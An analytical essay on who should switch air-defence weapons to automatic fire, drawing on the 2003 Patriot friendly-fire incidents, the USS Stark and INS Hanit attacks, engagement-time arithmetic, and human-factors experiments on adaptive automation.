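Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk, with a second F/A-18 nearby. Central Command published only a summary of its investigation. According to the Washington Post's account of that summary, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery near Karbala reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the battalion command post marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front detected the same track and concluded that the missile was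 aimed at the battery and the troops it was protecting. Each report made the others seem more reliable, but all three relied on the same type of radar and software, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it must have seemed at the time.

The command post then gave its order, and two interceptors launched. According to White's father, who spoke in interviews, White radioed that he could see them and tried to evade them, but they destroyed his jet in less than ten seconds.

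The accounts differ most about the seconds around the order:

| | Central Command's summary | Hawley | Riggs's Army sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was on the screen | White's jet, which operators mistook for a missile | A false missile track caused by radar interference | White's jet, with a ballistic missile's symbol |
| What the command post ordered | The battery to go "to launch status" | "Bring your launchers to ready" | The battery to bring its launchers up to operate |
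| What the officer wanted | To launch an interceptor quickly, by implication | To prepare to engage | Not stated |
| How the missiles left | Not stated | The system fired because the battery was in automatic | An automated sequence followed the order |

The phrase "launch status" comes from the summary as quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a copy of a December 2004 news story. The same passage says that the soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining that status but doesn't explain how. The Washington Post paraphrased the order as one to launch two missiles, which loses the distinction most important here, between ordering launch status and ordering a launch.

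In Hawley's version (first row), the computer showed a missile where there was no object. The interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker near the end of its flight and found White's aircraft, which happened to be in the area. The crew might have had no aircraft on the screen to recognise. If the operators had instead misread the jet's own track, a closer look might have saved the jet. Riggs reports that the soldiers could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but that the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

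There is probably no way to settle this, because none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working, according to Riggs's sources.

### An order to get ready

According to Hawley, the battery could fire at a supposed ballistic missile that night only if the computer had classified a track as one, the battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and a launcher was ready. The battery was already in automatic mode, and the computer had classified a false track as a ballistic missile. Only the launchers' standby status still prevented the battery from firing, and the order took them off standby.

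If the battery had been in semi-automatic mode, the same order would have readied the launchers and the system would have waited for an operator's approval, as the officer intended. In automatic mode, readying a launcher also gave the computer authority to fire it. Hawley thinks the officer, the battalion's tactical director, either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. The director lacked mode awareness about a weapon at another site, and the wording of the order would not have revealed the mistake.

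The arrangement resembles the Aegis Fire Inhibit Switch. Such a control works as a safeguard if everyone understands that releasing it may fire the weapon. On a warship, the sailor who turns the key is in the same room as the people who activated the doctrine. With Patriot in 2003, one group set the mode and another changed the launchers' status, and apparently neither treated its own action as the decision to fire.

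This was still an operator-invoked shift, since nobody claims that Patriot changed its own mode. But if Hawley is right, a person gave the machine engagement authority without meaning to. The debate about whether the person or the machine should make the change does not easily cover such a case, and a requirement that only operators may raise a weapon's autonomy would not have prevented it. Commanders could have required a separate order to release automatic fire, or displayed each battery's mode at the command post.

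Hawley considers semi-automatic mode too slow to use against ballistic missiles. Standby with automatic mode selected was a compromise, intended to give commanders a second look without losing the speed they needed once they had decided to fire.

There was very little time to take the order back. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptors in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, since the crew believed they were shooting at a missile and had no obvious reason to stop. Central Command's spokeswoman said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, which is consistent with the board's recommendation if senior officers rejected it.

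### Why the crews trusted the system

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success but identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. Encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share information well enough to give anyone a reliable picture of the sky. Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack better than the 2003 war. The protocol was "largely automatic", and the operators had learned to trust the software.

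The panel compared nine missile engagements with about 41,000 coalition sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Suppose the computer had wrongly labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile once in every 10,000 sorties. That would mean about four false labels alongside nine true ones, so almost a third of all missile labels would be wrong. With 500 enemy missiles and the same sorties, fewer than one label in a hundred would be wrong. A crew that fires at every missile symbol would be behaving sensibly in the second war and recklessly in the first, even though the computer is equally accurate in both. (The error rate is invented, and the calculation leaves out false tracks with no aircraft behind them.)

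The problem was probably worse, since Riggs, who was embedded with a Patriot unit before the invasion, reports hundreds of false missile tracks. Once, in Kuwait, a contractor's employee burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the war, but nobody warned the units in Kuwait.

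Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after almost a full day of boredom. The Army then asked Hawley's laboratory to study the accidents. Hawley answered that people are bad at watching a system that nearly always works, and slow to understand the situation when they suddenly have to intervene. Practice in controlling the system directly would help, but automation takes much of that practice away.

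Training had made this worse. After 1991, the Army reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews, apparently on the assumption that a more automated system needed less skill to operate. Crews practised fixed drills to qualify for duty and spent little time on ambiguous cases in which the computer might be wrong. According to the Army briefing described by Government Executive, officers had also concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and their skills in tracking aircraft had atrophied. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever authority the crew has on paper.

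Hawley had made much the same argument in an unpublished 1992 paper. A warrant officer on the Army's investigation later said the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

Some crews overruled the computer. About 100 miles south of the battery that shot down White, another Patriot crew saw the symbol for the second F/A-18 change to a missile symbol. The crew had an order to launch but also had more time, and its officers waited to examine the flight data. Riggs's sources also say that the next day, the battery that had fired on White displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once after losing contact with its command post. Its officers had authority to shoot but held fire because they no longer trusted the system. These accounts come from unnamed soldiers, but they suggest that crews could catch errors when they had both time to check and a reason to doubt the screen.

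### What the Army changed

After White's death, the Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each shot. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask, so this rule effectively took Patriot out of combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the rule was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

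The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists technical improvements. The Army gave battalion command posts satellite radios to connect them with the headquarters that identifies tracks and authorises engagements. It also improved the software that classifies objects and matches tracks from different radars, and revised its tactics. The announcement doesn't mention any change to the automatic mode. A month later, the Defense Science Board recommended a protocol with more operator oversight and control of major actions, supported by new displays and training.

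Hawley credits the Army with accepting that Patriot can be wrong. It added oversight to the chain of engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught soldiers to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training by much, and it continued to move soldiers to other jobs before they became expert. In operational tests of new software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, especially when the test departed from its script. Bode and Watts also conclude that the accidents led to some tactical changes but did not make militaries reconsider whether to keep adding automation to air defences.

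Hawley still supports automatic fire in some circumstances. A crew facing a saturation attack could do harm by trusting the system too little and interfering too much. Hawley wants crews to learn from experience when they can rely on the computer, but thinks the Army's training and weapons development make this difficult.

### Was the mode really the problem?

The accidents can also be explained without giving much weight to automatic mode, because correct classification of the two aircraft by the computer would have prevented the deaths in either mode. The Tornado Board's eight factors include poor classification criteria, a broken transponder and missing communications, but not the engagement mode. The Defense Science Board put identification first and shared awareness second, and said that both problems went beyond Patriot. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon head of weapons testing, told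 Government Executive that joint tests had revealed communications problems in identifying friendly aircraft by the early 1990s.

This explanation is the stronger one for the Tornado. The soldiers believed a missile was coming at them, their rules allowed them to shoot, and they had learned to do so quickly. They would probably have approved the launch if asked. Experiments on how people approve machine recommendations test this suspicion more directly. The Gettysburg's crew made a similar mistake in 2024, also with failed identification equipment and poor data links.

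How much the mode mattered in the F/A-18 case depends on what the tactical director meant. If the director wanted to fire at once, as Central Command's wording implies, the mode did little more than save a few seconds. If the director only wanted to prepare, the mode turned a classification error into a launch before anyone had decided to launch. Hawley's version is somewhat more likely because it is more specific than the official summary, comes from someone who studied the accident for the Army, and fits the account from Riggs's sources, who said that the order in effect "cocked the gun". It is not certain without the missing recordings.

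Even on this reading, the false track came first, and better software or communications might have prevented it. The mode affected whether people had time to notice the error. The crew farther south used that time to spare the second F/A-18, and the Tornado Board thought a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado too. Against a real missile, the same delay could have been fatal to the battery and the soldiers around it.

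### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran has caused new friendly-fire losses, but as of early December there were no public findings about engagement modes. On 2 March local time, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which at first suggested that a ground battery had again fired on friendly aircraft.

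In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, however, people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter of shooting down the F-15s. Air Data News noted that neither Central Command nor Kuwait had confirmed which weapon was responsible, and that the investigation was still open. If a fighter fired the missiles, the Patriot accidents do little to explain what happened.

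The United States lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, and its pilot ejected. Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026), so no ground-based air defence was involved.

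## USS Stark, INS Hanit and the argument from machine speed

Sailors died on the US frigate Stark in 1987 and the Israeli corvette Hanit in 2006 because no weapon fired, unlike in the Patriot accidents, where the firing itself killed people. Both ships carried a Phalanx gun that could fire automatically, but it was in standby when the missile arrived. These are the strongest cases for the view that letting operators choose the mode can lead to deaths. It is less clear whether a weapon that could switch modes itself would have saved anyone.

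### The Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq war, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the Stark in the central Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The U.S. Navy (2018) released Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's inquiry with the opinions blacked out, but its findings of fact give a timeline almost to the minute:

- 20.15: Captain Glenn Brindel tells the tactical action officer to keep a close eye on an Iraqi aircraft flying south.
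- 20.50: The sailor who operates the Phalanx leaves for the toilet.
- 20.58: The ship's radar picks up the aircraft. Brindel has just gone to his cabin.
- 21.03: A radar operator asks to send the aircraft a standard warning. The tactical action officer answers, "No, wait."
- 21.05: The Mirage turns towards the ship from 32.5 nautical miles away. Nobody in the combat information centre notices.
- 21.07: The Mirage fires its first missile. A lookout sees a bright light on the horizon and takes it for a surface vessel. The tactical action officer notices the turn and sends for the captain.
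- 21.08: The Mirage fires again. The ship radios two warnings, and a sailor goes up on deck to arm the chaff launchers.
- 21.09: The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later.

The Phalanx operator had still not returned, and nobody had moved the gun out of standby, even to its manual anti-air mode. The captain believed the ship was at a higher state of readiness than the officers on watch did. The executive officer, the ship's second in command, stood in the room for the last five minutes without finding out what was happening.

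Three days later, Brindel told reporters that the crew normally kept the Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, he also said the crew was switching the gun to automatic when the first missile hit, but the inquiry contradicts this. The newspaper's *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported Sharp's conclusion that the combat system, properly used, could have defended the ship and prevented the first hit. Brindel admitted to deficiencies in the watch but put most of the blame on radars and electronics that "did not function as advertised," according to a letter quoted in the newspaper's *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*.

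A 1988 analysis in the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute helps explain why the watch was so relaxed. Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 missions of this kind in the previous nine months and struck 40 ships, none of them American warships. Iraq was nearly an ally, and US controllers labelled its aircraft "strike support general" instead of hostile. One sailor was monitoring a receiver that should have picked up the missiles' own radars, but he had silenced its alarm because it went off too easily.

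### The Hanit

On 14 July 2006, two days into Israel's war with Hezbollah, the Hanit was patrolling about 16 kilometres off the Lebanese coast. Most of the crew were at dinner when an Iranian version of the Chinese C-802 missile struck the stern and killed four sailors.

The Israeli navy's first explanation resembled Brindel's. According to Greenberg, in *Inquiry*, the ship had an interception system that could fire automatically, but the navy had left it off because so many Israeli aircraft were flying nearby. Navy sources said they would have turned it on if they had known Hezbollah had such missiles. Globes' *Navy probe blames faulty intelligence for missile ship hit* (2006) adds that the ship's sensors detected the missile, but the operators had only 20 seconds to identify it.

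A fuller inquiry under Brigadier General Nir Maor was more critical. Greenberg's *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat* reports that about an hour before the attack, an officer had switched off some of the ship's defences without telling its commander. The navy had earlier information suggesting that Hezbollah might have anti-ship missiles, and one officer had raised the possibility that morning, but the navy considered the threat "imaginary and unfounded". Opall-Rome's *Israel Navy Faults Humans, Not Technology, for Ship Attack* reports that the ship's Barak interceptor missiles, Phalanx and decoy launchers all worked, but the Barak was off and the others were in standby. The Jerusalem Post's *Halutz wont oust Navy officers* reports that the navy removed the officer who had switched off the Barak from his post and barred him from serving on its ships.

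### Would a weapon that switched itself have helped?

On both ships, people had decided beforehand that no missile was coming, and they set their weapons accordingly. A system-invoked shift doesn't depend on that belief, which is the best reason to think it might have saved lives.

A weapon can raise its own autonomy only if it is powered, its sensors are running and it can fire regardless of its current mode. The officer who switched off the Hanit's Barak would also have switched off any automatic trigger built into it. The head of the Israeli navy thought the missile would have hit even with the defences running, since two other ships nearby took it for an Israeli aircraft. Opall-Rome's sources were more confident in the Barak. If the navy chief was right that the missile could be mistaken for an Israeli aircraft, an automatic trigger might have made the same mistake.

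The Stark's gun might not have stopped the missiles even on automatic. They approached near the edge of the arc it could cover, and the U.S. Naval Institute's analysis found no indication that it detected them. The gun had intermittently failed one of its self-tests, and the crew had not fired it since March. The analysis still argues that the tactical action officer should have put the gun on automatic, locked a fire-control radar on to the Mirage and turned the ship as soon as the aircraft turned towards it.

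### How much time a ship has

A ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. Radio waves bend slightly around the Earth, which extends the maximum detection range to about 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height) kilometres, with both heights in metres. For a radar 20 metres above the sea and a missile at 5 metres, the range is about 28 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, slightly faster than an Exocet, covers that distance in about 92 seconds. A supersonic missile at 850 metres per second takes about 33 seconds.

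The crew cannot use all of this time. Suppose that the ship needs 15 seconds to detect, track and classify the missile, that its interceptor averages 700 metres per second, and that it must hit the missile at least 2 kilometres away. Suppose also that it takes 3 seconds to tell whether a shot has missed. These figures are invented, but they show where the time goes:

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
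|---|---|---|
| From horizon to impact | 92 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Latest useful launch, counted from the horizon | 83 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Left for a person to decide, with one shot | 68 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Left for a person to decide, with time for a second shot after a miss | 59 seconds | None |

A trained officer has time to look at the track of one slow missile, ask a question and approve the shot. If the missile is fast, the officer can still approve one shot, but doing so leaves no time for another. The Phalanx allows even less time, because the slow missile would cross its one-mile range in about five seconds and the fast one in about two. The crew therefore has to choose the gun's mode before the missile is within range.

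When several missiles arrive at once, the limit is how fast one operator can decide. If an officer takes 10 seconds over each missile (also an invented figure), he or she can decide on six slow missiles that cross the horizon together in the 68 seconds available. The officer in the opening scene, who faced eight, would leave two unanswered. Against fast missiles, the same officer could deal with only one. If slow missiles cross the horizon four seconds apart, the officer falls six seconds further behind with each one and is too late for the eleventh. A second operator roughly doubles these numbers if the two work on different missiles.

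The officer could also approve a response to the whole group with a single decision, which is in effect an operator-invoked shift to automatic fire.

### The argument in premises

The case for letting the threat itself trigger the shift can be set out like this:

1. Some attacks leave too little time for a person to judge each missile before the last useful launch.
2. Crews cannot safely leave automatic fire on all the time, because friendly and civilian aircraft fly nearby.
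3. Crews sometimes fail to switch it on when an attack comes, because they are surprised, overloaded, absent or wrong about the threat.
4. A machine can recognise an attack early enough, and reliably enough, to switch in time.
5. The harm from its false alarms would be smaller than the harm from the attacks that it would help to stop.
6. Therefore a weapon should be able to switch itself to automatic fire when it recognises an attack.

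The arithmetic supports the first premise for fast missiles and large attacks. Both navies gave the second as the reason for their settings, and the two ships' cases are good evidence for the third. William Rouse, who helped develop adaptive automation in the 1970s, gave a more general reason to accept the third premise. He observed that someone with enough attention to spare to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little help.

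That leaves the fourth and fifth premises, which concern the machine, and neither ship provides much evidence for them.

### Inagaki's rejected takeoff

Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, worked out mathematically when a machine should act without human consent. His example in *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) is an airliner that gets an engine-failure alert while accelerating along the runway. The pilot should brake if the plane is below a speed called V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing. Near V1, the pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to act.

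In the model, the alert may be false, and the pilot may misread the situation (a burst tyre can feel like a failed engine) or hesitate. The harm from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances. Inagaki compared the expected loss after an alert if the pilot decides with the expected loss if the computer decides. Far below V1, the pilot should have authority. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. In between, the answer depends on the situation. Authority should therefore pass between pilot and computer as time runs out, and always giving it to the same one does not work as well.

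Inagaki also asked whether a better display could keep the pilot in charge. An "Engine failure" message means the pilot should abort the takeoff before V1 but continue it after V1, so the pilot has to interpret the message under pressure. A display that showed "Go" or "Abort" would remove that step. But in experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as passing authority back and forth between pilot and automation did.

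A defender of threat-triggered autonomy can treat the last moment for a useful launch as the equivalent of V1. The officer decides until that moment, and then the computer takes over. This is a better design than switching at the first sign of danger, because it takes authority from the officer only when the alternative is no decision.

The comparison has limits, though. An unnecessary aborted takeoff endangers mainly the people aboard, while an unnecessary missile launch can kill people on another aircraft who had no part in the decision. No enemy is trying to trigger false engine alerts during a takeoff, either. The computer also can't distinguish an officer who is deliberately holding fire from one who has frozen, unless it gives the officer a way to enter a refusal.

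### When is it worth firing?

The fifth premise can be made more exact. Let *p* be the probability that a contact is a real missile, *q* the chance that a shot would stop it, *H* the loss if a missile hits the ship, and *F* the loss if the ship shoots down something harmless. Firing gives the lower expected loss if

*p* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *F*,

which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *qH*).

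Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hit on the ship would kill 40 people and that a shot works 80 per cent of the time, so *qH* is 32. If the contact might instead be a friendly jet with a crew of two, firing is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 2/34, or about 6 per cent. If it might be an airliner with 290 people aboard, the threshold is 290/322, or about 90 per cent. Whether a given radar track justifies firing can therefore depend on whether the ship is in an empty sea or under an airway.

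Waiting can make the identification surer, but it lowers *q*, the chance of stopping a real missile. Suppose that *p* is 50 per cent, and that waiting ten more seconds would settle the identification but reduce *q* from 80 to 60 per cent. If the alternative to a missile is the two-seat jet, the expected loss is 5 lives from firing at once and 8 from waiting. If it is the airliner, the expected loss is 149 lives from firing at once and still 8 from waiting. A weapon that switches itself needs some way to distinguish these cases, and which case it is in depends on air traffic as well as on the missile.

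Real attacks are so rare that most alarms would be false. The U.S. Naval Institute's figures imply that if US ships had switched to automatic each time an Iraqi aircraft flew an attack mission, they would have had some 330 false alarms before the attack on the Stark, though many of those flights were probably nowhere near a US ship. A trigger that reacts only to missiles would do better, but perhaps not well enough. For example, if a ship tracked 20,000 harmless contacts and two missiles during a deployment, a trigger that caught both missiles and wrongly reacted to one harmless contact in 1,000 would go off 22 times, and 20 of those would be false alarms. Any given alarm would then have a 9 per cent chance of being real.

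That is above the threshold for the jet, so under the formula the ship would fire at ten friendly jets for every missile. No navy would accept this. The calculation counts only lives and omits the weapon's other effects on a fleet, including whether pilots would agree to fly near it.

Supporters of system-invoked shifts reasonably reply that changing modes doesn't itself fire the weapon. A false trigger does little harm if the weapon then applies a strict rule before firing and returns to manual when the contact turns out to be harmless. This works only if the firing rule uses information that the trigger didn't. If both rely on the same mistaken track, the second test adds almost nothing. False alarms also do harm before anyone fires, because crews learn to disable whatever produces them, as the Stark's receiver operator did.

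### Switching to automatic earlier

Critics can point out that the time for choosing a mode is often much longer than the time for choosing a target. The Stark's crew knew about the Mirage for an hour, and the aircraft turned towards them about four minutes before the first hit. Three days earlier, when another Mirage approaching the destroyer USS Coontz was 39 miles away, the crew asked it to identify itself, turned the ship to give its weapons a clear field, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. People took all of these steps in advance, and the U.S. Naval Institute's analysis offers them as the example the Stark should have followed.

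The Hanit case is harder to answer this way because nobody aboard expected a missile. A crew that is wrong about the threat won't switch to automatic mode early, and always switching early would put friendly aircraft at risk for hours at a time. A narrower automatic mode might reduce that risk. *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, in the Los Angeles Times, cites one source as saying that operators could program the Phalanx in any mode to look only for certain things, such as an object moving at the speed of a rocket. If so, a captain could have left such a rule running without much danger to slower aircraft. This standing authorisation would give most of the speed of a system-invoked shift while leaving the captain to decide whether to use it in that stretch of sea, but it wouldn't help if the captain saw no need for it.

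### Provoking the trigger

An enemy who knows that a ship reacts automatically can deliberately trigger that reaction. Off Lebanon, one missile passed the Hanit and struck a merchant ship farther out. The U.S. Naval Institute (2006) reported indications that Hezbollah had fired it high on purpose to distract the corvette's defences, though in Opall-Rome's account it simply overshot. Against a weapon that raises its own autonomy, a cheap decoy could use up interceptors before the real attack. Worse, it could trigger automatic fire while a friendly aircraft or an airliner was passing. The policy group ARI expects opponents to exploit reliance on autonomy through jamming, false inputs and manipulation.

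People can be deceived too, and an attacker can overwhelm a slow crew by sending more missiles than it can handle. Navies could keep the conditions that trigger automatic fire secret and vary them, but an enemy who probes for months may still work them out. It is probably more useful to limit what the weapon can do once triggered, for example by capping the number of shots and ending automatic fire after a minute unless a person extends it.

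### Two automated sides

Some writers fear a "flash war", in which automated forces react to each other faster than anyone can intervene. The name recalls the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and share prices collapsed within minutes. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises this literature, including the concern that the speed of autonomous weapons could cause escalation neither side wanted. In an interview with Rodriguez, Paul Scharre asked how anyone would end a war happening at superhuman speeds.

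*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known attempt to explore the idea, a RAND wargame with future autonomous systems. The report concludes that machine decisions could lead to inadvertent escalation, partly because of their speed and partly because machines interpret situations differently from people. A wargame can reveal a plausible route to disaster, but it provides little evidence of how likely that route is, and Wong and colleagues recommend playing more scenarios.

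The worry is weaker for a ship's last line of defence. Two ships whose guns fire only at incoming missiles cannot draw each other into a fight, because neither gun's shots would set off the other. A loop needs weapons that shoot back at the launcher, but adding them would be a small change for a navy. The Stark's main missiles could have been used only against the Mirage, so a trigger that covered them would have authorised the ship to kill an Iraqi pilot. No one aboard fired back, and Washington treated the attack as a mistake. That restraint was possible because people made the decision after the shooting had stopped.

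The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests borrowing the circuit breakers that stock exchanges introduced after 2010, which halt trading when prices move too violently. Unlike an exchange, which can stop every trader at once, a navy can halt only its own weapons and may be under attack when it does. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* accepts that machine speed is one source of risk but holds that stability between nuclear powers depends fundamentally on whether each could still retaliate after a first strike. On that view, a clash between automated ships would be dangerous but would not necessarily lead to nuclear war.

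### Drone swarms

Drones have made the case for automatic defence more pressing but have changed its form. In memos of September and November 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to treat slow approvals of counter-drone weapons as an operational risk. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the later memo requires them to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Some recent drone intrusions over US bases reportedly involved coordinated swarms that stayed for long periods.

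The reasoning is close to the third premise because it treats failing to act as a choice with harmful consequences. But these memos concern paperwork and do not cover who selects automatic fire. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to shorten one kind of approval from months to days or weeks. A base can remove that delay and still require a person to approve every shot.

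Small drones are usually much slower than missiles, so the pressure on the operator comes from their number. In an invented example, 40 drones approach at 50 metres per second and radar detects them 4 kilometres away, which leaves 80 seconds. An operator who spends five seconds on each can approve 16 shots, and the other 24 drones get through. But the same operator has time to decide that the group is hostile and switch on automatic fire against everything in that part of the sky. A visible swarm therefore strengthens the case for automatic fire much more than the case for letting the weapon switch to it on its own.

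ARI has proposed that Congress guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before any autonomous lethal engagement. By the figures in the table above, a ship facing a supersonic missile could wait five seconds and still have time for one shot, but not for a second. The proposal lets commanders waive the rule and excludes time-critical defensive systems, so it would probably not apply to a weapon like Phalanx. Against slower drones, the crew would usually have five seconds to spare, unless they first saw the swarm a few hundred metres away.

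## Experiments on who should switch automation on

The Stark and Hanit cases show that crews sometimes fail to switch on automatic fire, but not whether a machine would time the switch better. Human-factors researchers have compared operator-invoked and system-invoked automation in laboratories since about 2000. Most of their volunteers were students, and the task passed between person and machine was usually harmless, such as steering a circle or watching gauges.

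### A brain signal or a space bar

Bailey and colleagues gave 40 students three tasks at once. They had to hold a drifting circle on cross hairs with a joystick, keep the fuel in two tanks at a set level, and catch occasional failures in a row of gauges. The computer could take over the joystick task, and for half of the students it did so according to a measure of engagement from their own brain waves. Each of the other students received the same switches between manual and automatic control as one student in the first group, regardless of their own brain waves.

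A second experiment, with another 40 students, replaced the brain signal with the space bar. One press automated the joystick task for ten seconds. Half of the students could press it. For the rest, the automation again switched on at the same times as it had for somebody else.

The students who used the space bar to control the automation managed the fuel worse than their partners, who had no say in when it switched on. They also rated their workload higher, at 73 out of 100 against 61. The brain-signal group in the first experiment had an average workload rating of 59, about 20 per cent below the space-bar group, but the two groups' performance did not differ significantly. Bailey and colleagues concluded that deciding when to automate is itself a task.

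The first experiment undercuts this as evidence for letting the machine switch. Students whose own brain signals drove the switching did no better on any of the three tasks than students who got a stranger's switches, and their workload was not significantly lower. (Among students inclined to trust automation, however, those with their own signal remembered the surrounding displays better.) The relief therefore probably came from not having to decide rather than from the machine's good timing, and a weapon that went to automatic at arbitrary moments would also spare its officer that decision.

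The ten-second limit made choosing automation more laborious than necessary. A student who wanted a minute of help had to press the space bar six times, whereas an Aegis captain activates a doctrine statement once. Bailey and colleagues accept that a longer period might have suited people better. Most students with the space bar kept the joystick task automatic only about 7 per cent of the time, although a few reached 40 per cent.

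### Imposing a change or suggesting it

In *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001), 17 students kept two reservoirs within limits while they reset gauges and clicked on a bar whenever it turned red. The computer could take over the gauges. When the computer made the switch itself, it did so because a reservoir was outside the limits. In some conditions, slow or missed responses on the other tasks also triggered the switch.

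| Who switched | Average screen updates with the gauges automated | Gauge warnings answered | Mode errors per automated update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student, both ways | 19 | 86% | 1.4% |
| The computer to automatic, the student back | 53 | 93% | 6.1% |
| The computer, both ways | 30 | 87% | 9.4% |

A mode error here was a student pressing a gauge key while the computer was already handling the gauges. Students who did their own switching used the automation least, but they rarely lost track of who was handling the gauges. When the computer switched the automation both on and off, mode errors were nearly seven times as frequent. Montgomery attributes this to students being notified of each change, by a tone and a changed label, without being involved in it.

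Students who controlled the switching also scored the most points. But the scoring gave no credit for gauges that the computer reset, and the students' lead disappeared once Montgomery corrected for this.

Montgomery then tried a compromise with 18 students. The computer sounded a tone when it calculated that a change was due, and the student pressed the key. If the student ignored the tone, the mode display turned from white to blue and eventually to red. Students made fewer mode errors this way than when the computer switched to automatic by itself.

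Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a thesis at North Carolina State University, tested a similar compromise on 40 novices at a simulated air traffic control task. Their performance on a secondary gauge-watching task triggered the changes in automation. In one trial the computer suggested each change and waited for the person to accept it, and in another it imposed the change. During automated periods, people performed better if the computer had suggested the change than if it had imposed it. Clamann had expected suggestions to hurt performance when the automation helped with analysis and decisions, because considering a suggestion takes thought, but the results showed no sign of this.

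People can decline a suggestion that comes at a bad moment, so the automated periods may have been better chosen when the computer suggested them. That complicates the comparison, but it is also a reason to seek the operator's approval. For a weapon, the obvious drawback is that someone has to be there to respond. On the Stark, the tone prompting a response would have sounded while the Phalanx operator was away from his post.

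Johnson's *Teaming With Technology* (2025) discusses an experiment by Sauer and colleagues (2012) in which 36 people ran a simulated industrial process in noise and in quiet. Some chose the level of automation themselves. For others, the computer changed it after certain events or when their performance dropped. No arrangement clearly led to better performance than the others. People who chose for themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident, while those whose automation changed when their performance dropped reported the most workload, fatigue and anxiety. Johnson suggests that people experience such a change as a correction. This might explain why the workload result differs from that of Bailey and colleagues, whose students had no reason to read a change as a comment on their work.

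In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) had students distinguish short lines and tones from longer ones with the help of a computer that was right 90 per cent of the time. The students did better when the researchers assigned them a level of help than when they could choose among four, and the researchers warn that the control people want may differ from the control they need. But the assigned level stayed fixed, so the study did not test system-invoked shifts. If anything, the result favours setting the level beforehand, as a captain does with doctrine.

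### The Dutch naval trials

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, came much closer to the work of a warship. They designed a combat management system that moves work between officer and machine by itself. Crews use this kind of software to follow tracks and direct weapons. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, by de Greef and Arciszewski, gives the fullest account.

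The team had found it hard to divide the work by task alone, so their design also divides it by track. For each aircraft or vessel near the ship, somebody has to establish what type it is, whether it is friendly, how dangerous it is and whether to engage it. An officer might keep all of this for a dozen suspicious contacts while the machine identifies thirty airliners. The machine assesses every track all the time, whoever is responsible for it, and stores its conclusions separately from the officer's. To shift a track, the system simply starts acting on the machine's conclusions without waiting for the officer. There are four levels:

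- ADVICE: the officer does the work and can call up the machine's opinion with a key press.
- CONSENT: the officer does the work, and the machine points out where its view differs.
- VETO: the machine does the work and alerts the officer to its actions, so that the officer can intervene.
- SYSTEM: the machine does the work without alerting the officer.

The name CONSENT is misleading, because at that level the machine proposes no action for approval. VETO is close to management by exception.

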